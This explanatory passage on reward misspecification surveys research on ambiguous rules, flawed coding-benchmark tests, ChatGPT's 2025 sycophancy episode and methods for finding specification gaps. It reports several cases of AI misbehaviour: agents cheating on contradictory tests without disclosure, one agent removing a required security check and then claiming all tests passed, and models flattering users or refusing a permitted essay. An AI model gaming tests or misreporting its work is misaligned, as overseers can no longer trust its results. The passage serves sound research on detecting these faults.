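Mahajan and colleagues also found that many models don't have a settled ranking. When the models could answer that two values were equal or that it depended on the situation, they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. A model's stated ranking predicted its choices in the dilemmas better when only the remaining, firmer preferences were counted. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices were left to rank. A forced choice can therefore make a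 model that is nearly indifferent between two values appear to prioritise one.

### Methods borrowed from courts

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI training has few safeguards comparable to those the American legal system uses to deal with vague or conflicting rules. The paper compares that system with constitutional AI, where writing the principles is like legislating, judging answers by them is like ruling in court, and training on those judgements is like enforcing the law. Courts limit disagreement by ranking some laws above others, following earlier decisions and using accepted rules of interpretation. They can also strike down a law that is too vague, and agencies or legislatures can reword an unclear one.

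In one example, a version of GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A passenger told the model that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them because continued confinement might do more harm. The model's interpretation of "harm" changed with the circumstances, although the rules stayed the same.

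To measure how much readings of the same rule differ, He and colleagues took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five language models whether answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85% of conversations.

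They measure disagreement by entropy, which is also used to measure how random a policy is. Entropy is 0 bits when all judges agree, about 0.41 when 12 judges split 11 to 1, and 1 when they split evenly.

The first remedy was to tell all five models how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies that He and colleagues adapted from legal practice. One was to read the rule narrowly, keeping to its text, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. Without guidance, most models leaned towards broad readings, but how strongly they did so varied by model and rule. The researchers tested the strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules with the most disagreement. For every rule, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the models had no guidance. Designers can't expect one strategy to work for every rule, because many strategies helped with the rule against unsupported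 assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each answer 12 times, once with each strategy, to imitate 12 reasonable readers. A smaller model then looked for wording on which those readers agreed. In one version, it saw three conversations that had caused disagreement and proposed ten rewrites. The program kept the rewrite with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement was less than 0.01. In the other version, GRPO trained the smaller model with a reward that combined agreement among the readers with similarity to the original text:

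reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average entropy) + β × similarity

The weight β determined how strongly training discouraged large edits. The best rewrites from the two versions reduced disagreement substantially on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting:

| Original rule, shortened | Main change | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
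| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites replace a requirement to do something with a ban on doing the opposite, which probably explains much of the gain. A cake recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but people could disagree about whether it discourages torture. The new rule is easier to apply because it requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals thought the meaning hadn't changed substantially. Even so, an answer that describes slavery without criticising it could satisfy the new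 rule and break the old one.

He and colleagues studied one rule at a time, so their experiments cover vague wording but not conflicts between rules. Stress tests of complete model specifications are better suited to finding those conflicts. The 12 readers in the rewriting experiment were also the same model with different prompts, so if that model misunderstands a word, all 12 may misunderstand it in the same way.

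He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with what a rule's author intended. Readers easily agree on a rule that every answer satisfies, such as one that requires an answer to contain words. The similarity term discourages such a drastic rewrite, but it measures changes in characters, not in meaning. Inserting "not" into a rule changes only a few characters, and all 12 readers could then agree on the opposite of what its author wanted.

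## Why gaps often come to light only in practice

He and his colleagues could rewrite unclear rules because they already had conversations on which readers disagreed. The designer of a new reward has no such examples, and often discovers a gap only when the trained system's behaviour exposes it.

### Contracts that nobody can complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies the payment for every action in every possible situation. People can rarely write one. They can't foresee everything, drafting extra terms takes time and money, and a court can't enforce terms about things that nobody can observe or prove. For example, a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Reward designers face similar obstacles. They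 may not think of scuff marks, may not want to spend time on them, or may have no sensor that detects them.

Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps with shared norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward covers only boxes. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

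A general rule against disturbing the surroundings would not replace this judgement, because most people would sacrifice the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that a robust solution needs AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against taking them.

A language model trained on human writing can probably predict that people would object to a broken vase, but a reward that counts only boxes doesn't favour acting on it. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the models that cheated usually recognised the conflict between task and test but seldom disclosed it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract argument to language models and points out that even a term like "no harmful bias" is incomplete, because what counts as harmful depends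 on context.

Economists have also studied gaps that the designer knows about but can't measure well. A school may pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a self-driving car's courtesy to other drivers can only be measured unreliably, the car may need a smaller reward for speed so that the courtesy measure still affects how it drives. Designers can use this remedy only if they already know what the reward fails to capture.

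### Behaviours that designers don't imagine

Designers tend to test a reward on behaviours they can imagine, such as a prompt delivery, a late one and a lost parcel. A reward that scores these in the right order can still have gaps, because training produces many other behaviours. Suppose an untrained delivery robot earns an extra point once in 10,000 attempts by accidentally scanning the same parcel twice. Someone who watches 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing this. A million training attempts would include about 100 cases even if the robot never learned from them, and training makes each rewarded behaviour more likely. The robot can learn to scan parcels twice without understanding the scanner. As *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes, repeated reward feedback is enough to find a flaw in a program that checks answers, without access to its code.

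The boat race is an early example. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score in the game CoastRunners would reflect progress towards finishing the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. Watching people play would probably not have exposed the problem, because most people try to finish the race.

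A reward that worked with one learning algorithm may also fail with a better one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one misses.

### How practitioners design rewards

Designers mostly adjust rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their most recent reward this way. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

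The researchers also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and had to avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

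With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that solved the task. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant chose these rewards:

| Agent's state | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the numbers look like a sensible ranking. The agent earns points there for being hungry but not thirsty, and it risks a penalty for becoming thirsty on the way if it leaves for the food. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

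Each training run used one random arrangement of food and water, and a third of the possible arrangements put them in opposite corners. Someone who tried a reward in only one run therefore had a two-in-three chance of not seeing how it worked in those arrangements.

Many participants also fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that performed much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate simulation, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the resulting agents did the real task. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). Some of this difference comes from how quickly agents learn rather than which behaviour the reward favours,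 but a designer who only watches the agent can't easily tell which is responsible.

This was one artificial task with a short time limit, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects. Participants also made the task harder than it had to be. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties.

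### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with the company's model specification and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data.

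Each change, including the addition of a reward, had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's stated goals had not changed. But OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Tests before release gave mixed results. The model generally did well on offline tests, which run it on prepared questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the new version.

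The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

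The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers. It could confirm that training had made answers more popular, but not that popular answers were good for users. How much the ratings contributed to the fault is uncertain, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

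A later fault was harmless but took longer to trace. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits. Months later, the company traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

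### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues put contradictory tests into ImpossibleBench on purpose, but OpenAI found many accidental mismatches in the benchmarks it used to measure programming ability. OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 for the new set.

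OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, re-examines 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4%:

- **Too narrow (35.5%):** the tests required details that the description left open. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
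- **Too wide (18.8%):** the tests checked for something the description didn't request. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The audit focused on problems that a model often failed, so its rate of flawed problems doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the roughly 82 flawed problems it found are already 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

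OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them, and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate is right, at least 10 percentage points of that final score came from broken tasks. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests check so little that they accept an incomplete solution.

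The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history.

### When similar tests become rewards

Developers also use tests like these to reward models during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team describes collecting past code changes from GitHub and rewarding a model when its solution passes the accompanying tests. Flaws in the tests therefore affect what the model learns, as well as how well it appears to perform. The model can be denied reward for a correct solution if the tests are too strict, or rewarded for a wrong one if they check too little. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes wrong solutions that earn reward this way but look like honest attempts, so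 a search for obvious cheating would miss them.

When a test requires a detail that the task description omits, a model that already knows the answer also has an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to identify a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention. In the Qwen Team's training data, a model passed 72.3% of the time when it retrieved material containing the solution, compared with 60.0% overall.

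The Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests and trained a model on the rest. This improved the model's results on two benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on a third. Part of the measured gain therefore depends on SWE-bench Pro's tests, which may themselves be flawed.

Some errors do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. When each group of answers had up to a 20% chance of having all its results reversed, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with accurate tests, although the statistical uncertainty allows for a somewhat larger loss. If the probability of reversal is p, the average training signal is roughly (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% it still points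 in the right direction, with about 60% of its strength.

That result depends on drawing new errors each time the model attempts a problem, so that they partly cancel out. A test that requires "get_annotation" rejects the same correct solutions every time, and more training doesn't cancel out this error. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover such persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether code would pass. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made.

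### Could designers have found these gaps earlier?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument supports the view that almost every reward leaves something out, but it doesn't show that a particular omission was impossible to find in time.

Better checks would probably have caught several of these faults. Booth and colleagues identified the faulty rewards by calculating the best policy for every arrangement of food and water. OpenAI's model specification already discouraged sycophancy, so the company knew what to test for. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who hoped the company would now have tests for every goal in the specification.

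The coding benchmarks are a harder case because reviewers did check them and still missed many flaws. Comparing a description with its tests can reveal that the tests require a function name the description doesn't state, but doing this thoroughly for hundreds of problems takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI says such flaws are easier to find now because AI models can inspect tests and solutions in much greater depth. It may therefore be reasonable in 2026 to expect checks that would have taken too much expert time in 2024.

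Hardly anyone would have thought to test whether a model mentions goblins too often. The Qwen Team argues that people often can't state everything they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. But designers can look for unexpected changes without naming the fault in advance. Comparing word frequencies between GPT-5.1 and its predecessor could have revealed the 175% rise in the use of "goblin" before release. Someone would still have had to decide whether the rise mattered, and OpenAI did not find it especially alarming at first.

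Leaving some gaps for later can also be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes sign an incomplete contract because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. A developer can similarly release a system, watch how it behaves and revise the reward. This works best when faults show up quickly and are easy to correct. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 on data with many mentions of goblins before it found what caused them.

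## Checking an objective for ambiguity before training

OpenAI took months to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, but designers can find some gaps in an objective before training starts, because they already have the reward function, the planned training situations and any written instructions or tests. They can compare rival readings of the objective, try to prove that two requirements conflict, or look for passages that readers interpret differently.

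### Comparing rival objectives

Goal-environment ambiguity means that two goals favour the same behaviour throughout training. A designer can check for it in four steps:

1. Write down the intended objective and some plausible rivals.
2. Work out the best behaviour under each objective in every planned training situation.
3. If a rival always agrees with the intended objective, search for a possible situation where the two favour different behaviour.
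4. Make sure the reward is correct in that situation, and add it to training.

For the delivery robot, the intended objective is to follow the label. Two rivals are "take red things to dock 3" and "take everything to dock 3":

| Parcel | Follow the label | Red things to dock 3 | Everything to dock 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, for dock 3 | Dock 3 | Dock 3 | Dock 3 |
| Blue, for dock 5 | Dock 5 | Any dock | Dock 3 |
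| Red, for dock 5 | Dock 5 | Dock 3 | Dock 3 |

The planned training contains only the first kind of parcel, so all three objectives agree. Adding blue parcels for dock 5 would rule out only the last objective. Adding red parcels for dock 5 is better because it would rule out both alternatives to the intended objective.

Rewards have to be compared by the behaviour they favour, because potential shaping can make two rewards look very different even when they favour the same plans. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance between rewards that ignores such changes and doesn't require training a policy. A small distance limits how much the designer can lose by using one reward in place of the other. A large distance doesn't show that the rewards disagree in the planned training situations, so the designer still has to check whether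 they do.

This method's weak point is its list of rival goals, because the designer may not think of the one the robot will learn. Any finite set of situations is consistent with infinitely many goals, including "follow the label until Friday".

### Letting a program search for the difference

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate much of this search. They start from the observation that designers usually write a reward that works in a few environments and revise it when it fails in another. Their program therefore treats the current reward as evidence of what the designer wants:

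1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in the current environments.
2. The program gives each of many candidate rewards a probability. A candidate gains probability if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the designer's reward produced.
3. The program samples new environments and estimates how much the designer's response to each would reduce its uncertainty.
4. It shows the designer the most informative environment. The designer revises the reward, and the process repeats.

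Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the label goal and the colour goal, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. A red parcel for dock 3 gives no information, because the designer would accept the same delivery under either goal. With a red parcel for dock 5, a designer who wants robots to follow labels will probably write a reward for following them. Another Boltzmann model, used for the designer, gives this a probability of 99.3% at β = 5. The designer's response then reduces the uncertainty by about 0.94 bits on average, so the program would propose this parcel.

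He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and closeness to other cars. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than showing the designers random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

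They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The resulting cars broke the fewest of seven driving rules, such as avoiding collisions, when the program chose the environments by how informative they were. It also found near misses with another vehicle that broke none of the rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them.

The method isn't guaranteed to find a failure, and someone has to supply a realistic range of environments. It also takes a lot of computation, because the program must plan the best behaviour for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 planning problems per round. Finally, the candidate rewards differ only in how they weight the features the designer provided. If none of the features concerns the floor, no candidate will penalise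 scuff marks, although the designer might notice the marks while watching and add a feature.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids the planning by comparing imagined outcomes. In one version of the method, a pair of outcomes is contested if two reward functions that fit the data so far rank them in opposite orders. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point and the penalty for each scuff mark is between 0 and 0.5. Ten deliveries with eight marks could be worth anything from 2 points less to 2 points more than eight deliveries with no marks, so this pair is contested. Ten deliveries with only two marks are better than the clean alternative at any penalty in that range, so asking the designer to compare them would not narrow the range.

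In three simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, this approach gave more accurate rewards than having a language model write the reward directly. But some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, so the robot may never have to choose between a contested pair.

Related methods look for the same kind of gap at other stages. While the agent learns, the regret-based training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied searches for levels that reveal the gap. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that detects which features a person's demonstrations leave underspecified.

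### Proving that a description and its tests conflict

When a task has both a written description and automatic tests, a designer can also check whether any program could satisfy both. ImpossibleBench showed that coding agents often cheat when no program can. In *SpecGuard* (October 2026), Biyani and Dvijotham try to prove that such a conflict exists before an agent starts work. In their example of an undetected conflict, an agent trying to pass an altered test removed a security measure that the task description had told it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

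SpecGuard uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean program.
2. The model separately translates each test into Lean, recording its inputs and the result it requires, without correcting anything.
3. The model writes a connector, which runs the Lean program on each test's inputs and compares the output with the required result.
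4. Lean checks a proof that at least one comparison fails.

One task required years to have four digits, with zeros in front if necessary. The altered test expected "001" for the year 1. The Lean program, written only from the description and code, returned "0001", so the two disagreed. Because both values are definite, Lean could settle the matter by calculation. The resulting proof, called a certificate, establishes that

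there is no f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)

where f is any program, Spec is the translated description and Test is the translated tests.

SpecGuard can also report a conflict without a certificate if running the Lean program reveals a disagreement. It returns "inconclusive" when it can't connect a test to the description. For instance, a description of how to stack matrices doesn't determine the result of a test that multiplies them.

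### How well the proofs work

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and compared SpecGuard with a judge, which took the majority of five verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, a missed conflict is one that the method wrongly cleared, and a false alarm is a reported conflict in an unaltered task:

| Method and model | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
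|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge but also detected slightly fewer, because it was inconclusive on 34.9% of the conflicted tasks, while the judge always gave a definite verdict. Its value therefore depends on what a developer does with inconclusive tasks. Holding them back stops about 92% of the conflicted tasks, along with roughly 24% of the sound ones. Letting them through allows 43% of the conflicted tasks to reach the agent, slightly more than with the judge.

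SpecGuard did better when it was given the original tests as well as the altered ones. Detection with GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 73.9% and certification to 67.0%. Developers don't usually have a correct version to compare against, unless someone has just edited a test that used to be right. With the same information, a simpler method that modelled the intended behaviour in Python detected 74.8% of conflicts. Lean therefore doesn't seem to help find more conflicts, but it does let anyone recheck the proof without trusting the model that produced it.

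Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from reports of faulty tests in GitHub projects. SpecGuard flagged nine (eight with a certificate), cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. People had already noticed all of these conflicts, so the result doesn't show how well SpecGuard would find unnoticed ones.

### Why the proof doesn't cover the original task

A certificate proves that two translations are incompatible. It shows that the original description and tests are incompatible only if the translations are faithful and the connector compares them properly. If the model had misread the description of the year format and written a program that returns "01" for the year 1, Lean would have accepted a logically valid proof that this program conflicts with the correct test, which expects "0001". The description itself would not conflict with that test.

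An expert in Lean examined 60 certificates for tasks with altered tests, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from the Claude models were faithful, compared with 10 of Kimi K3's 15. One faulty certificate was for a test that expected an error when the program saved an image. The translation could not represent errors, so the connector reported a failed test without checking the expected result. The verdict was right, but Lean would have accepted the same proof whatever result the test required.

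Some certificates probably also hide an ambiguity in the task description. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description doesn't specify, so "inconclusive" would be the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless produced certificates in 32.0% of its runs on these tasks, and these certificates made up about 9% of its total. The model presumably made an assumption about the behaviour, perhaps from the existing code, and then proved that the test contradicted that assumption. The detection figures count these cases as successes because the test had been altered.

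SpecGuard's "no conflict" verdict is weaker still, because SpecGuard doesn't prove that a satisfactory program exists. Tests can also agree with a description but check too little of it. In Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues' *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote tests from detailed descriptions of 165 applications. Although 96.1% of the best agent's tests were valid, they caught only 55.5% of planted faults. Having an agent write more tests is therefore an unreliable way to close the gaps in a reward.

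### Looking for disagreement

Principles for a language model's behaviour are harder to translate into Lean than a date format is. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal version would lose distinctions such as those between "must", "should" and "may". An alternative is to leave the text as it is and look for situations where models respond differently.

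Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, did this on a large scale:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Language models wrote a request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values, and two further versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. After removing failed attempts and close duplicates, the researchers had more than 300,000 requests.
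3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. An automatic classifier then matched each real answer to this scale.
5. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

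One user asked for a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud would definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats, for a board meeting in 30 minutes. If six models had complied and scored 5 on following the user's instructions, and six had objected and scored 1, the standard deviation would have been about 2. Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among the models.

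The researchers then checked whether disagreement among models indicated problems in OpenAI's model specification. Three judge models assessed answers from five OpenAI models, and a majority vote decided whether each answer complied. If the five answers differ widely, one of them may well break a clear rule, but if all five fail, it is more likely that no answer could satisfy the specification. All five answers failed or had unclear compliance on 1.1% of random requests and 5.1% of requests with high disagreement among the OpenAI models. In a finer comparison, the share rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

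Even when models disagreed most, at least one complied with the rules in about 90% of cases. High disagreement therefore doesn't establish that the rules are faulty, but it is a good reason for a person to read them. When the researchers read some of the flagged cases, they found real conflicts between rules. One request had both risky and legitimate uses, so answering it broke safety rules and refusing it broke the rule to assume good intentions.

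Disagreement between models also revealed cases where the specification ranked different answers equally. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives. The judges found every answer compliant, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

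### Disagreement without ambiguity, and the reverse

Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. The twelve models came from four companies and differed in training and ability. Xie and colleagues point out that even OpenAI's own models may have learned from different versions of its specification. The compliance check only partly removes this problem, because the judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the judges' disagreement to unclear wording, but some judges could also be stricter in general.

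A better test is to change the text and keep the models fixed. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, asked six models to label conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime, first using one-paragraph definitions and then using detailed documents with rulings on borderline cases. With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the detailed documents, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in one case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. The models and conversations were the same, so the short definitions must have caused much of the original disagreement.

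Agreement can also be misleading, because models may share a misreading. Models from the same family tend to have the same biases, so Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. They consider this a breach of the specification's rule on presenting any point of view, but the disagreement score was low because the models had all refused.

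Xie and colleagues avoided both problems by examining the text directly. Their program, VeriSpec, divided OpenAI's specification into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour, and sorted related rules into groups. It compared only rules of equal authority, because the specification already ranks rules of different authority. To report an inconsistency, a language model had to describe a situation in which two rules applied, explain why no answer could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

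VeriSpec reported 13 inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five. One arises when a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to faulty code and return only the code. Under the specification, the model should leave everything else unchanged, but code for practical use should also run without syntax errors. OpenAI began internal discussions after receiving the five reports. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies the specification contains, so the share VeriSpec missed is unknown.

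### Which gaps each check can reveal

The robot's problems show how differently these checks perform:

| Problem | Comparing rivals | Formal proof | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training parcels are red and go to dock 3 | Yes, if the list includes a rival based on colour | No | Unlikely |
| The reward omits scuff marks | Yes, if a rival includes the floor | No | Only if readers disagree about the floor |
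| Speed and quiet have no agreed weights | Yes, by comparing different weights | No | Likely |
| Two notes conflict when the right corridor is blocked | Yes, if someone considers the blockage | Yes, if the formal model includes it | Likely, if the readers know about it |

The red parcels are a problem with the training data, not with the instruction to follow the label. Several readers would interpret that instruction the same way, and a test with a red parcel for dock 3 is consistent with it. Only comparing what each goal would require in the planned situations can reveal that following the label and following the colour never lead to different actions in training.

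If a designer asks five language models whether a robot should scuff the floor to save a step, all five may say no, because their answers reflect what people usually want. Their agreement would suggest that the instruction is clear, even though the reward still favours the tight turn that scuffs the floor. It is therefore safer to ask the models what the written reward favours than what the robot should do.

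A formal proof is most useful when the requirements are exact. The robot's notes about parcels and meetings conflict only when the right corridor is blocked and a meeting lasts until midnight, so someone has to include those facts before a program can prove that no route satisfies both. "Be fast" and "be quiet" don't contradict each other in this way, because every trip is fast and quiet to some degree.

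None of these checks would probably have revealed ChatGPT's goblins in advance, because the preference for them was in the scores the reward gave to actual answers. The designers would have had to examine a sample of those scores to find it.

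## Resolving ambiguity by asking and by acting cautiously

Checks before training can't cover situations nobody has imagined. A system that treats its reward as uncertain can still cope with them by avoiding actions that would be bad under some plausible reading of the reward, or by asking a person which reading is right.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea behind He and Dragan's program, which is that a stated reward is evidence about what the designer wants. A robot that knows which situations the designer had in mind can work out which goals would have led someone to write that reward.

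In their main example, Alice designs a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. A robot that follows this reward literally may drive straight through lava when it meets some. Inverse reward design instead calculates how probable each candidate for the true reward is:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

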